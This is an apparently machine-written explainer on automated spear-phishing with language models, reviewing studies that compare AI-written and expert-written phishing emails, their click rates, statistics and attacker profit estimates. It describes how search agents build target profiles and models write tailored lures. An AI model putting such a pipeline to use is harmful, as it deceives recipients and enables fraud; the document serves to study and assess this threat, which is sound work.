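# Automated spear-phishing that imitates trusted contacts, compared with human experts

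## What is spear-phishing, and how is its success measured?

Phishing is fraud in which someone sends a deceptive message to get the recipient to click a link, reveal information, pay money or grant access to an account. Most of it arrives by email, though attackers also use text messages, phone calls and workplace chat. The official definitions collected by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) mostly concern the theft of information, and in several of them the attacker poses as a legitimate business or a reputable person.

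Phishing remains a common way into an organization. It was the attackers' first way in for 16% of the more than 22,000 confirmed breaches covered by Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, compared with 31% for software flaws and 13% for the abuse of login details. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts 2025 losses from business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as an executive or a supplier to redirect a payment, at $3 billion. Neither figure distinguishes machine-written messages from human-written ones.

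The two main forms of phishing are generic phishing, in which everyone gets the same message, and spear-phishing, which attackers tailor to a particular person or small group. Suppose Mara Lind, who looks after the seed collection of a regional botanic garden, and fifty thousand strangers receive the same email about an undelivered parcel. This is generic phishing. A week later, Lind alone receives an email that mentions a talk she gave on seed storage in May, which the sender found on the garden's website. It offers a link to the programme of a follow-up workshop that does not exist. This is spear-phishing. The invented workshop is the pretext, the story that gives Lind a reason to believe the message. The sender's notes on her post, her talk and her co-authors make up a target profile.

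Tailoring a message takes an attacker time and some skill, so generic phishing has long been easier. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) notes that large language models, AI systems that generate text on request, reduce the time, expertise and cost of drafting a convincing message, but that low cost does not make every message convincing. Researchers have therefore begun to test messages from models against messages from human experts. To interpret those tests, readers need to know who each message appeared to come from and what the researchers counted as success.

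### Four kinds of apparent sender

The apparent sender is the person or body a message claims to come from. Lind's workshop email could carry four quite different ones:

- **An institution.** The conference office writes, with no individual behind it whom Lind would know.
- **A plausible stranger.** A researcher Lind has never met writes and claims to have heard the talk.
- **A stranger who mentions someone the target knows.** The same unknown researcher adds that Lind's co-author suggested getting in touch.
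- **A known contact.** The email appears to come from the co-author.

Francia and colleagues used nearly the same division to sort the emails in their own survey. They coded whether the apparent sender was a department or other entity, a named person, a named person who mentioned a coworker of the recipient, or a coworker of the recipient. They note that such codes record how a message presents its sender and cannot establish whether the recipient would find that sender familiar.

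Any claim that a machine can pass as a trusted colleague depends on distinguishing these four kinds of sender. If Lind opens a link from an unknown researcher, she has found it plausible that a stranger would write to her, but she hasn't mistaken the sender for her co-author, whose habits of greeting, spelling and complaint she knows from years of correspondence. Recipients trust a known contact more than a stranger, but they also have much more to check the message against, so one cannot assume that impersonating a known contact works best.

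The four kinds don't depend on how much personal detail a message contains. A stranger's email may be full of facts about Lind's work, while a message in her director's name may be one line with no facts. "Lateral phishing", which comes or seems to come from inside the recipient's own organization, can also fall under more than one of the four kinds. A message from the garden's personnel department (an institution), a new employee at another site (a stranger) or the director (a known contact) would count as lateral. The name on a message is also distinct from the account that sent it. An attacker may write in the co-author's name from an unrelated address, or may have taken over the co-author's real mailbox, in which case checking the address would not help.

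### What each measure counts, and what it leaves out

Most experiments report a click rate, the share of recipients who open the link. The rate depends on whether researchers count all messages sent or only those delivered. If an attacker sends the workshop email to 1,000 people, a spam filter stops 100 copies, and 90 people click, the click rate is 9% of messages sent and 10% of messages delivered. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the logs of a university's simulated phishing campaigns, uses delivered messages. This suits a study of how employees behave, but it is less suitable for judging a whole attack because it hides any difference in how often two authors' messages get past the filter.

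A click also doesn't necessarily lead to harm. The person may have been curious, or may have opened the link to investigate it, and mail-security software that follows links automatically can add clicks that no human made. How often a click leads to access depends on what the linked page asks for and how well the account is defended. John Wilson, a threat researcher at the security company Fortra, nevertheless considers clicks the most important measure for judging training. He is quoted in Help Net Security's *The best-funded companies open the most phishing attachments* as saying that a single click can let in malicious software without the victim typing a password. That argument is sound for attacks of that type, but weaker for attacks that require a password or a payment.

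Password entry is a stricter test than clicking, but it applies only when the message leads to a login page, so Hydari and colleagues calculate it only for campaigns that could produce it. It doesn't show whether the password was genuine or whether a second login check would have stopped the intruder. Password entry is one form of compliance, which means doing what the message asks beyond clicking, such as installing an app, approving a request, sending a file or paying an invoice. The compliance rate comes closest to measuring what an attacker wants, but it is hard to measure because researchers can't let their subjects transfer real money. Compliance rates from two studies are comparable only if the messages asked for similar things.

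Some researchers also count reports to security staff. A report can lead the security team to block the message for everyone else. Hydari and colleagues note that an employee may click and then report the same email, so they define "safe handling" as a report without a click. In Fortra's simulations, according to Help Net Security, employees in the defence sector reported close to a quarter of the messages and also clicked on 13% of the links. A low reporting rate does not prove that a message fooled anyone, because many people recognize a phishing email and delete it without reporting it.

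The last measure is stated intention, which is what people say in a survey that they would do. Francia and colleagues showed participants emails they knew to be simulated and asked them to choose between opening the link, investigating, deleting and reporting. They state explicitly that choosing the link is not an observed click. The participants had no genuine mail to distinguish from the fakes, no option to ignore a message and no pressing work of their own, and questions about phishing at the start may have put them on guard. The method is easier to justify ethically than a field test, because a survey can show messages that name real coworkers and projects to people who have agreed to read them, whereas a field test would send these highly personal deceptions into real workplaces. Researchers therefore have the most reason to settle for stated intentions when they study the kinds of message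 that matter most for impersonation.

Official statistics also depend on the definition. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the British government's technology department (DSIT), found that 38% of businesses had experienced phishing in the previous twelve months, meaning that staff had received fraudulent emails or been directed to fraudulent websites. The figure for phishing as a crime was 18%. This counts only cases in which someone engaged with the message or the attacker targeted a specific recipient or organization, and it excludes cases that led to a further crime. The total therefore leaves out some of the most damaging phishing, such as emails that let in ransomware (software that locks an organization's files until it pays), which the survey records as ransomware instead.

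Click rates also depend on how hard an email is for its audience to detect. A parcel notice may fool half the staff of a busy mail-order firm but nobody at a botanic garden. NIST developed its Phish Scale to rate this difficulty, because click rates alone can mislead managers who use them to judge their training. Likewise, if one study reports a 30% click rate and another reports 50%, the difference may reflect the audiences or pretexts more than who or what wrote the emails.

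### What a fair contest with human experts requires

To test whether a model writes better phishing emails than an expert, researchers have to keep nearly everything else the same. They do this mainly through random assignment, in which chance decides who receives the model's message and who receives the expert's. Without it, differences between the recipients can be mistaken for differences between the model and the expert. Hydari and colleagues describe a similar problem in evaluating phishing training. Many organizations train employees at the moment they click on a simulated phishing message, so the employees who get the training are those who were already prone to click. Simply comparing them with their colleagues makes the training look worse than it is.

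The model and the expert also need the same information. If the model works from a full target profile of Lind and the expert gets only her name and employer, the result shows the value of the profile. The apparent sender, the request, the sending address and the hour of delivery should also match. The recipients should have similar jobs, similar training and the same mail filters. This matters most when someone compares a model's click rate from one study with an expert's from another, because recipients were not randomly assigned between the two groups. A third group that receives generic phishing is useful because it shows how many people would have clicked anyway.

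It is harder to decide how much time the human experts should get. An expert with five minutes per message will write something different from one with an afternoon. Either limit can be valid, because the short one resembles a campaign against thousands of people and the long one an attempt on a single valuable target, but a study must state which it used. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models on chemical and biological risks, requires any report with a human comparison group to give at least the time allowed and a description of the resources participants had. Its reason also applies to phishing. People who lack time or resources perform below their ability, and comparing a model with them makes it look more dangerous than it is.

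An "expert" might be a professional who runs simulated attacks for clients, a security trainer, a graduate student who has read the literature, or a working criminal, and these people may not all write equally good phishing emails. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret research experiments, defines the term precisely. Its organizers recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to the tasks and paid each of them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts then attempted each task with the same AI coding assistant and the same limits on time and computing as the AI systems, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The organizers used the best human attempt at each task as the expert standard, which is more demanding than using the average.

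Few phishing experiments could do all of that, but researchers still have to decide how many experts will write messages, whether to compare the model with the best experts or the average one, and whether the experts may use AI themselves. In a human-in-the-loop condition, people check the model's messages and may edit them before they are sent, so a win can't be credited to the model alone.

### Why group size matters

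If 5 of 10 people click in one test and 500 of 1,000 click in another, both click rates are 50%. One more click would raise the first rate to 60% but the second only to 50.1%, so chance affects the result of the smaller test far more.

A confidence interval puts a number on this. It is the range of true values that the data are reasonably compatible with, by convention at the 95% level: if researchers repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. For a click rate *p* among *n* people, a common approximation is

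*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If 5 of 10 people click, the interval runs from about 19% to 81%, but if 500 of 1,000 click, it runs from about 47% to 53%. Testing a hundred times as many people makes the interval about ten times narrower, because its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size.

A tie in a small test is weak evidence that a model and an expert perform equally well. If each writes to ten people and gets five clicks, the 95% interval for the difference between their click rates, by the same approximation, runs from 44 percentage points in the expert's favour to 44 points in the model's. If each wrote to 1,000 people and half of each group clicked, the interval would narrow to about 4 points either way, which would give some support to a claim that the two perform alike.

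Verizon's rule of thumb for such cases is that if two intervals overlap, one cannot really say which value is larger. This rule is conservative. If 500 of 1,000 people click on one message and 550 of 1,000 click on another, the two intervals overlap slightly, but the interval for the difference is roughly 0.6 to 9.4 percentage points, which excludes zero. When a study reports the interval for the difference, it is the better guide.

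A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation among recipients, so it cannot correct a faulty study design. If an expert writes one poor email and a thousand people receive it, the study will give a very precise estimate of how well that email works but little evidence about experts in general.

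## How does a language model turn public data into a personal message?

Hazell (2023) showed early on, in *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, that a model could do both the research and the writing for spear-phishing. Hazell collected the Wikipedia page of every British Member of Parliament elected in 2019 and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 condense each page into a biography. OpenAI's models then used the members' constituencies, parties and interests to write more than 600 personalized emails, at a fraction of a cent each. Hazell never sent the emails, so the study did not test whether they would deceive anyone. Members of Parliament are also unusually easy to research because each has a page that is clearly about them. For most other people, the software first has to work out who the target is.

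Later systems follow the same steps. The software looks for public pages about the target, discards information about other people and condenses the rest into a profile. It then picks an apparent sender, writes the message and records what the recipient does. An early error carries through to the end. For example, if the software confuses Mara Lind from the botanic garden with a chemistry teacher of the same name, even a well-written email will invite her to the wrong conference.

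### Finding the right person

Two research teams built such systems and sent the emails to real recipients, but the systems started with very different amounts of information. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people, who stated their affiliation and main field when they signed up. For participants in the automated groups, a search agent (a model that chooses its own searches and opens web pages) used those two facts to look for more. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and usually stopped after two to five sources, once it had found enough. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote the emails. Both models date from 2024.

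Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, gave their system only the work email addresses of 7,741 employees of a German university. Their software searched the web for each address and read the first five results. They ran small, freely available models on their own hardware to imitate an attacker who avoids commercial AI services to stay secret.

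The search found nothing for 3,731 of the 7,741 addresses, so the team could send those employees only generic phishing.

The search may return information about the wrong person. Heiding and colleagues rated their own system's profiles and judged 88% to be accurate and sufficient. Another 8% described the right person but contained limited information, and 4% described the wrong person. Those shares correspond to 45, 4 and 2 of the 51 emails in the two groups that used the tool, so the 95% confidence interval for the 88% is roughly 79% to 97%. Participants had supplied their affiliation and field, which helped the agent identify the right person even when the name was common. An attacker who has only a name or an address should expect more mistakes.

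Czybik and colleagues give no comparable accuracy figure. They report that some profiles mixed information about different people with similar names and others were too generic. They consider profile quality the main limitation of their system.

Search engines cause some of the mistakes models make when collecting personal details. Kim, Song and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Go Online*, had models collect the contact details of computer scientists at ten universities. Models that saw only the search engine's short excerpts often got phone numbers and office addresses wrong, because an excerpt could mix the details of several professors. Models that could open the pages did much better, and GPT-4o found the names of 570 professors and the email addresses of 95.9% of them this way. Students were harder to research because many publish little about themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to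 find a list of students on 10% of the professors' websites because it followed only clearly marked links, while GPT-4o also tried less clearly marked ones.

Targets are the best judges of whether their profiles are accurate. In *Social-HUMINT*, Casoria and Romano (2026) asked 14 people to check profiles that a chain of models had compiled from their LinkedIn and Facebook pages. The participants marked 711 extracted facts as correct and 15 as incorrect, and noticed 25 omissions. The resulting F1 score, which combines the share of extracted facts that are correct with the share of available facts that the software found, is 97.3%. Compiling profiles from these pages is easier than searching the open web, because a social media profile normally belongs to one person and arranges the facts under headings. Casoria and Romano did not send any phishing messages.

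### Choosing a sender and writing the message

Besides an accurate profile of the target, a personal message needs a suitable sender and topic. Czybik and colleagues prepared a set of fictitious senders for five kinds of academic business, such as conference invitations and training courses, and a model picked the sender that best suited each profile. These senders were plausible outsiders, not people the targets knew. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the Berlin institute where two of the researchers work, instead opens with an email that seems to come from a colleague.

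A fixed list of senders can suit some targets badly. A conference invitation would seem natural to a lecturer but odd to a payroll clerk. Kim and colleagues instead had the model devise a situation in which the target might expect an email, and then a sender to match. Casoria and Romano tested how well a person's preferences could be predicted from a profile. Their system predicted how participants would rank four options and identified their first choice correctly about 52% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It did best on questions about how people communicate and worst on questions about their interests.

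When a model lacks a fact that the message needs, it may leave a visible gap or make something up. When Kim and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash write social media posts in professors' names, it left placeholders where the research area should have been. Czybik and colleagues read every email before it went out and removed four with inappropriate content, which they suspect the model had made up. They checked only for harm, so emails with ordinary mistakes still went out.

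Beforehand, Heiding and colleagues put considerable effort into the instructions Claude used to write the messages, so "fully automated" describes the work on each target, not the work of building the system.

Both teams gave each recipient an individual link and logged the clicks. Heiding and colleagues designed their tool to use these results to improve later messages, but their experiment compared four types of email rather than earlier and later rounds, so it doesn't show how much this feedback helps. Czybik and colleagues analysed clicks only in aggregate to protect the employees, so they can compare groups of recipients but can't tell which individual emails worked.

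### Why more data did not make messages more personal

Czybik and colleagues divided the recipients of automated spear-phishing into three groups of about 1,100 people by profile length. Those with the longest profiles clicked only about half as often as the others, although one would expect a longer profile to give a model more to work with. To find out why, the researchers measured how much of the text was kept from one stage to the next.

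The first comparison measured how closely the words in the profile matched those in the filtered web text, on a scale from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions). Sixty percent of the profiles scored 0.4 or lower in the group with the least data, and 0.2 or lower in the group with the most. The model mostly reused the original wording when it had little text but rephrased it when it had a lot, and rephrasing gave it more chances to drop a detail or add a false one.

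The median share of a profile's words that reappeared in the email was 17% for the longest profiles and 18% for the other two groups.

Finally, the researchers listed the 15 most frequent words in each profile and in the matching email, leaving out words like "the". They scored the overlap by dividing the number of shared words by the number of different words in the two lists combined. A score of 0.1 or lower means the lists shared at most two words. Of the emails based on the longest profiles, 70% scored that low, compared with 62% for medium profiles and 65% for short ones.

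Czybik and colleagues conclude that the model paraphrased and generalized when it had a lot of material, so its emails reused fewer concrete details and became less convincing. An email based on three facts about Lind will probably mention her talk on seed storage, while one based on thirty may praise her contribution to plant conservation, which would fit any of her colleagues equally well.

The drop in clicks is clear, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker. The differences on the second and third measures are small, and the second measures only the share of a profile's words that reappear in the email. If 17% of the words in a 700-word profile reappear, the email contains 119 of them; if 18% of the words in a 400-word profile reappear, it contains 72. An email based on a rich profile could therefore contain more of the profile's words than one based on a sparse profile. None of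 the measures distinguishes a revealing detail, such as the name of a project, from an ordinary word.

People with a large public presence may also be warier. Czybik and colleagues tested this by sending generic phishing emails to 200 people from each group. The group with the least data and the group with the most each had 10 clicks from 183 delivered messages. This is evidence against a general difference in caution, although prominent researchers may still be better at recognizing dubious conference invitations, which the personalized system tended to write.

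Casoria and Romano found a similar loss of detail at an earlier stage. Their lowest F1 score, 84.1%, was for the participant with the most data, who accounted for 20 of the 25 omissions. The software listed only 12 of that person's 28 certificates. This is a single case, and they used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, for this step. Czybik and colleagues also used small models, and ChatGPT wrote better profiles in their informal trial with a few volunteers. Small models may therefore be poor at selecting from long material, in which case stronger models would make better use of the same data.

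### High scores for emails that nobody received

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, May 2026) used social media instead of staff pages. The researchers chose 200 public Instagram accounts at random from a pool of 10,000 and collected 3,268 posts from the year to June 2024. Five models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemma 7B and Llama 3.3) used the posts to write 17,916 emails, none of which the researchers sent. Each email combined one of seven kinds of deception, such as an enticing offer or a false alarm, with some personal context, such as a place or a hobby. The models could decline to write an email if the posts contained too little material, and their totals ranged from 1,423 emails for Gemini to 5,045 for Gemma.

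Here too, additional data soon brought little benefit. A measure of how varied the words in an account's posts were barely changed after about ten posts, although further posts continued to mention new people, places and organizations. An account's posts contained eight or nine such names on average. The emails contained 17 to 50, but only one or two of these came from the posts, and the models made up most of the rest. So few names carried over partly because the researchers had asked for emails built around a single piece of personal context.

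To measure quality, Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues scored each email yes or no on eight points:

- relevance to the target's posts
- persuasiveness
- emotional manipulation
- personalization
- natural language
- a specific request
- a credible sender
- technical sophistication, such as a realistic-looking web address

Three models that had not written the email judged it, and the majority verdict counted. As a check, two people scored 150 of the emails, and the models' majority verdict matched theirs on 97.75% of the 1,200 points judged. GPT-4 did best overall, with 99.7% of its emails rated persuasive and 87.7% rated as having a credible sender. Only 57.3% of Llama's emails were rated as having a credible sender, because many used generic pseudonyms such as "ComedyLover".

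These scores rate an email's text and don't measure whether recipients click. Models and people gave closely matching scores, which shows only that they applied the criteria in the same way. When nearly every email passes, the scores also can't distinguish good emails from better ones. Heiding and colleagues would have changed nothing in 71% of their AI-written emails, yet only about half of the recipients clicked. Whether people believe an email is genuine also predicts their behaviour imperfectly. Kim and colleagues surveyed 60 people about emails that models had written to them using web search, and considerably more said they would click than thought the emails were genuine.

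Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues also surveyed 70 people who were not the targets of the emails. Half rated model-written emails and half rated real phishing emails from an industry database, and both groups also saw some genuine office emails. On a five-point scale of suspicion, the model-written emails averaged 2.75 and the real phishing emails 4.44. The participants who rated the model-written emails found the genuine ones more suspicious, at 3.11. However, an outsider cannot tell which details in an email are true. An invented friend or club may make a message look specific to a stranger, but the target would know that the friend or club does not exist.

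## Did automated messages match human experts in the 101-person study?

Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 people who had signed up for a study. Of those who received a fully automated email, 54% clicked, the same share as for an email written by human experts. An adapted piece of spam drew clicks from 12%. The figures first appeared in a preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), and a journal published a revised version in 2026. The results are good evidence that a tailored email can draw more clicks than an ordinary phishing email, but much weaker evidence that the model writes as well as an expert, because each group had only about 25 people and the experts wrote just one email.

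### Who took part and what they received

The researchers recruited participants through university mailing lists and flyers on and around campuses, offering each a $5 gift card or a donation of the same value. In the sign-up survey, they told participants to expect "targeted marketing emails" based on the affiliation and field they gave. They did not mention phishing or click tracking, because knowing about either would have put participants on their guard. A university ethics board approved the deception, the links led only to a harmless survey, and the researchers explained everything afterwards.

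After removing three duplicate sign-ups, the researchers had 101 participants. Just over half worked or studied in computing and technology or in the life sciences and health care. A spreadsheet's randomizing function divided the participants into four groups:

- The control group received generic phishing, a single email adapted from spam that advertised a research workshop costing $320.
- The human expert group also received a single email, in which the researchers invited students to apply for posts as research assistants.
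- The automated group received individual emails, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote from each person's target profile.
- The human-in-the-loop group received emails from the same system, but two of the researchers first checked each profile and message and could change them.

Participants who clicked went straight to a page with questions about why they had clicked and whether anything about the email had seemed suspicious. The others received the same questions about a week later.

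Every example email the researchers printed appears to come from a plausible stranger, such as an invented academic or research coordinator. The study therefore tests whether people at universities will follow up an unexpected offer from someone in their line of work, not whether a model can pass for someone they know.

Unlike most office workers, the participants were also expecting emails from strangers about their own field. This probably made the emails easier to believe, so 54% is a poor guide to how many ordinary employees would click. Random assignment gives every group the same expectations, which largely protects the comparison between groups. The expectations could still skew it, because someone who expects marketing tailored to her research may find a tailored email less surprising than an advertisement addressed to researchers in general.

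### What the clicks can establish

The journal version gives click rates of 11.5%, 54.2%, 53.8% and 56.0%. If each of the four groups had about a quarter of the participants, only one set of group sizes fits these rates and adds up to 101 people. One passage in the paper assigns 25 people to the automated group and 26 to the human-in-the-loop group, but no whole number of clicks among 25 people gives the automated group's rate of 53.8%, so the two sizes must be swapped.

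| Group | Clicks | Click rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| Automated | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
| Human-in-the-loop | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

The rates are calculated from everyone assigned to a group, so they are based on messages sent. During pilot tests, the researchers dropped spam texts that mail filters blocked, because they wanted to measure how people react to phishing rather than how well filters work.

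The intervals in the table use Wilson's method, which the researchers also chose for their chart. The usual simple approximation works badly when groups are small and rates are close to zero. For the control group it gives an interval from about −1% to 24%, and a negative click rate is impossible. Wilson's interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96. It pulls the estimate slightly towards 50% and always stays between 0% and 100%.

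The automated emails beat the control email by 42 percentage points, with an interval of about 20 to 65 points by the simple approximation. The expert email beat the control by 43 points. Chance differences among the recipients cannot plausibly explain either gap.

The expert email's click rate was 0.3 points higher than that of the automated emails, but the interval for the difference runs from about 28 points in the experts' favour to 27 in the model's. The data are consistent with experts getting clicks from 65% of similar people and the model from 45%, or the reverse. Heiding and colleagues write that the automated emails performed "on par" with the experts' email. This is accurate for the 50 people in the two groups, but the study can't establish that it holds for anyone else.

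The researchers used a power calculation to estimate how many participants they needed for a good chance of detecting a real difference. They assumed a large effect and arrived at 100 to 125 people. That assumption was reasonable for comparing tailored emails with spam, but there was no reason to expect a large difference between a good model and a good expert. With 25 people in each group and a click rate of 54% in one, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the other group's rate is at least about 35 percentage points higher or lower. A confidence interval for the difference of 10 points either way would have required about 190 people per group, and one of 5 points either way about 760.

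Small numbers also account for the apparent benefit of human checking. The automated and human-in-the-loop groups each had 14 clicks, and the human-in-the-loop rate is two percentage points higher only because that group had one person fewer. The two researchers who did the checking corrected the profile for 8% of the emails and the text for 48%, and three quarters of the text edits changed no more than a few words. Such light editing would probably make little difference, but a group of 25 was too small to reveal a modest benefit.

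The preprint adds that only 60 of the 101 participants showed any activity after signing up, and suggests that the true click rates might be higher among people who read their email. That may be right, but dividing the 44 people who clicked by 60 would give an inflated rate of 73%. The researchers counted people as active if they clicked or claimed their reward within a week, so the 60 include everyone who clicked but exclude anyone who read the email, distrusted it and ignored the reward.

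### How strong was the control email?

The gain over the control depends on which emails the control group received. Heiding and colleagues edited real spam until ordinary email programs accepted it, and made it slightly relevant to recipients by advertising a workshop for researchers. They had expected fewer than 5% of recipients to click.

Besides being untailored, the control email asked for money, whereas the expert email offered a position and the printed example of an automated email offered a research collaboration. The preprint's copy of the control email also contains a grammatical mistake and advertises a workshop starting in February 2024, while the deadlines in the other two emails fall in November 2024. If recipients saw those dates, they were being asked to pay for a workshop that had ended months earlier.

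Some of the 42 points may therefore come from a more attractive offer and more careful writing rather than from the target profiles. A fairer test of the profiles would send one group an untailored invitation to join a research project and another group the same invitation with personal details added. The expert email was close to that untailored invitation, and it did as well as the individual emails.

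Participants' explanations give some evidence that tailoring helped. They said personalization had increased their trust in the message in about 40% of responses from each group that received model-written emails, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group. But everyone in the expert group received the same text, so people can find an email personal when it merely suits many people like them. The most common reason for suspicion was the sender, because the researchers had to use an address on their own domain. The researchers caution that they categorized these answers by discussing them together and did not check whether independent readers would have categorized them the same way.

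### One expert email for the whole group

Heiding and colleagues wrote the expert email themselves, following published advice on phishing and persuasion. One of them, Arun Vishwanath, wrote *The Weakest Link*, a book on phishing that supplied part of that advice. The email presented its sender as a researcher at a well-known university, set a deadline and hinted that places were limited. It described an interdisciplinary project so the same text could suit everyone in the group.

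The experts and the model therefore had different tasks. The researchers distinguish three degrees of personalization:

- mild or none, such as a request to update software that the target may not even use
- semi-personalized, which requires knowing where a person works or studies and in what field
- hyper-personalized, which can draw on the person's latest projects, interests and collaborators

The researchers aimed for the second degree of personalization in the expert email and the third in the automated ones. They did not give any expert a participant's profile and ask for an email to that participant alone. The experiment therefore compares one well-chosen email for a group with 26 emails for individuals, and cannot show whether experts or automation would do better with the same information.

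To measure how much time the system saved, two of the researchers researched four people by hand and wrote to each individually, which took about 23 minutes of research and 10 minutes of writing per person. No group in the experiment received emails made this way, so the study has no click rate for them to compare with that of the automated emails.

Because everyone in the expert group received the same email, the 13 clicks measure how well one text worked. Another expert, or the same experts on another day, might have written one that drew clicks from 30% or 70% of these people. The confidence interval does not account for this variation. The audience also suited the text unusually well. Heiding and colleagues say it would probably fail in a company or among a more varied public, and an invitation to students would be unlikely to interest Mara Lind, who already works at the botanic garden.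 The automated emails' click rate should fall less in those settings, since the system can choose a new pretext for each target, but the study did not test them there.

The team's instructions to Claude drew on the same advice about persuasion, so human expertise went into both sides of the contest.

### The link error

A formatting mistake also complicates the expert result. The link should have covered only a few words near the end of the email, but in 11 of the 24 copies it extended over the remaining 25 words, making several lines clickable. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked.

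Heiding and colleagues compare this rate, which they give as 72%, with the 54% for the whole expert group, which includes the 11 people who received faulty copies. The cleaner comparison is with the 13 people who received the email as intended. Five of them clicked, or 38%, which makes the gap 34 points instead of 18.

The researchers offer three explanations. The large link may have drawn attention to the offer, or the visible mistake may have made the email seem more human and so more genuine. The journal version adds that with only 11 affected emails the difference may be "statistical noise", a caution missing from the preprint. Chance could well explain even the larger gap. If the mistake had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about one time in eight, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. A larger link is also easier to tap by accident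 on a phone, which would add clicks that don't reflect trust in the email.

If the mistake raised the number of clicks, the intended email would have had a click rate below 54%, and the model's emails may have done better. But 5 clicks from 13 people, taken alone, are compatible with a true rate from about 18% to 64%. The error could have raised the experts' click rate, while the lack of individual information could have lowered it, and the data don't show which effect was larger.

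### Does automation make phishing more profitable?

Heiding and colleagues also estimate what an attacker would earn. Their model subtracts costs from expected revenue for each email and divides by the time the email takes. Written out in the way that reproduces their published figures, it is

profit per hour = (*m* × *p* × *q* − *C*) / *t* − *w*.

Here *m* is the payoff from a successful attack, *p* is the probability of a click, and *q* is the conversion rate, the probability that a click leads to a payoff. *C* is the fixed cost of sending one email, including any charge for using the AI models, and *t* is the hours of human time it takes. *w* is the hourly wage the attacker could earn in an ordinary job instead.

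The researchers use an industry estimate of $136 per payoff and, in their middle case, assume that 2.35% of clicks lead to one. With 53.8% of recipients clicking, an automated email brings in an average of $136 × 0.538 × 0.0235, or about $1.72, which falls to $1.67 after 5 cents in fixed costs. At one minute of human time per email, an attacker sends 60 an hour and earns about $100. For attackers outside rich countries, the researchers subtract a global average wage of $2.25 an hour, which leaves about $98.

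An expert email brings in slightly more, about $1.73, and its fixed costs are only 1 cent. But each one takes 30 minutes in the model, so expert emails earn $3.44 an hour after fixed costs. Subtracting the wage leaves about $1.20.

The two methods therefore earn almost the same amount per recipient, and nearly all of the difference in hourly profit comes from the assumption that each recipient takes 1 minute with automation and 30 minutes with an expert. The 30-minute figure does not match the experiment, in which all 24 people in the expert group received the same text. If that text took 30 minutes to write, the time per recipient was 1.25 minutes, and the expert's hourly profit rises from $1.20 to about $80. With 30 recipients it would be about $101, slightly more than the automated emails earn.

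The researchers' own timings confirm that thirty minutes is a reasonable estimate for an expert to research and write an email for one person. But the 54% click rate comes from the shared email. The model therefore combines the time needed to write individual emails with the click rate for a shared one. The study did not measure how often people click on emails that experts write individually.

The figure of one minute of human time per automated email is also uncertain. Elsewhere the paper describes the automated process as needing no human time. At two minutes per email, the hourly profit would fall to about $48, and as the time approaches zero, the hourly profit grows without limit. Profit per recipient is less sensitive to this figure. After subtracting the wage for the time spent, it is about $1.63 for an automated email and $0.60 for an expert email that takes half an hour. Automation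 is therefore nearly three times as profitable per recipient, compared with about 80 times as profitable per hour.

The conversion rate is the weakest number in the model. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate for phishing, so they borrowed rates from marketing: 0.6% for real estate (the lowest of any industry), 2.35% for the median and 7.9% for food and drink (the highest). Someone who follows a link to a shop is in quite a different situation from someone who follows one to a false login page. The researchers point out that people who fall for the email may be easier to deceive again, or may notice the fraud on the next page.

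Automated emails come out ahead of expert emails at all three rates, but the rate determines whether they are profitable. For an attacker who could earn the average US wage of $34.55 an hour, automated emails lose $11.20 an hour at the lowest rate and make $309.60 at the highest. Expert emails lose money at all three. The assumed wage also matters. The preprint used an average Russian wage of $5.47 for attackers abroad, and expert emails lost $2.00 an hour at the middle rate. The journal version reports a gain of $1.20 instead.

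The click probability comes from volunteers who expected tailored email. If only 10% of an attacker's targets clicked, the $98 an hour would fall to about $14. The model also leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money, so the researchers think their profit estimates are probably too high. Both methods would require that time, so including it would narrow the gap between them.

The researchers put development of the system at 260 hours and $62 an hour, about $16,000 in total. If the attacker's other time is valued at the lower wage of $2.25 an hour, the attacker would recover this cost after about 9,900 targets at the middle conversion rate, 2,800 at the highest and 46,000 at the lowest. These thresholds may be too high for some attackers, because the $62 rate is based on an American machine-learning salary. Someone who could build the tool at $2.25 an hour would break even after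 about 360 targets at the middle rate.

The paper's claim that AI raises the profitability of phishing by up to 50 times for large campaigns depends on all these assumptions. In the journal version's table, the ratio of hourly profits for attackers abroad is about 36 at the highest conversion rate and about 80 at the middle one, where the experts' profit is so close to zero that small changes greatly affect the ratio. The saving in labour behind the claim is better supported. Researching one person and writing to them took about 34 minutes by hand, though the researchers timed this for only four people, and the automated system did the same work for about 4 cents.

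### How "54% against 12%" became a general fact about AI phishing

The study's two most quoted numbers are the rates for the automated emails and the control, which are often cited without the experts' rate of 54%.

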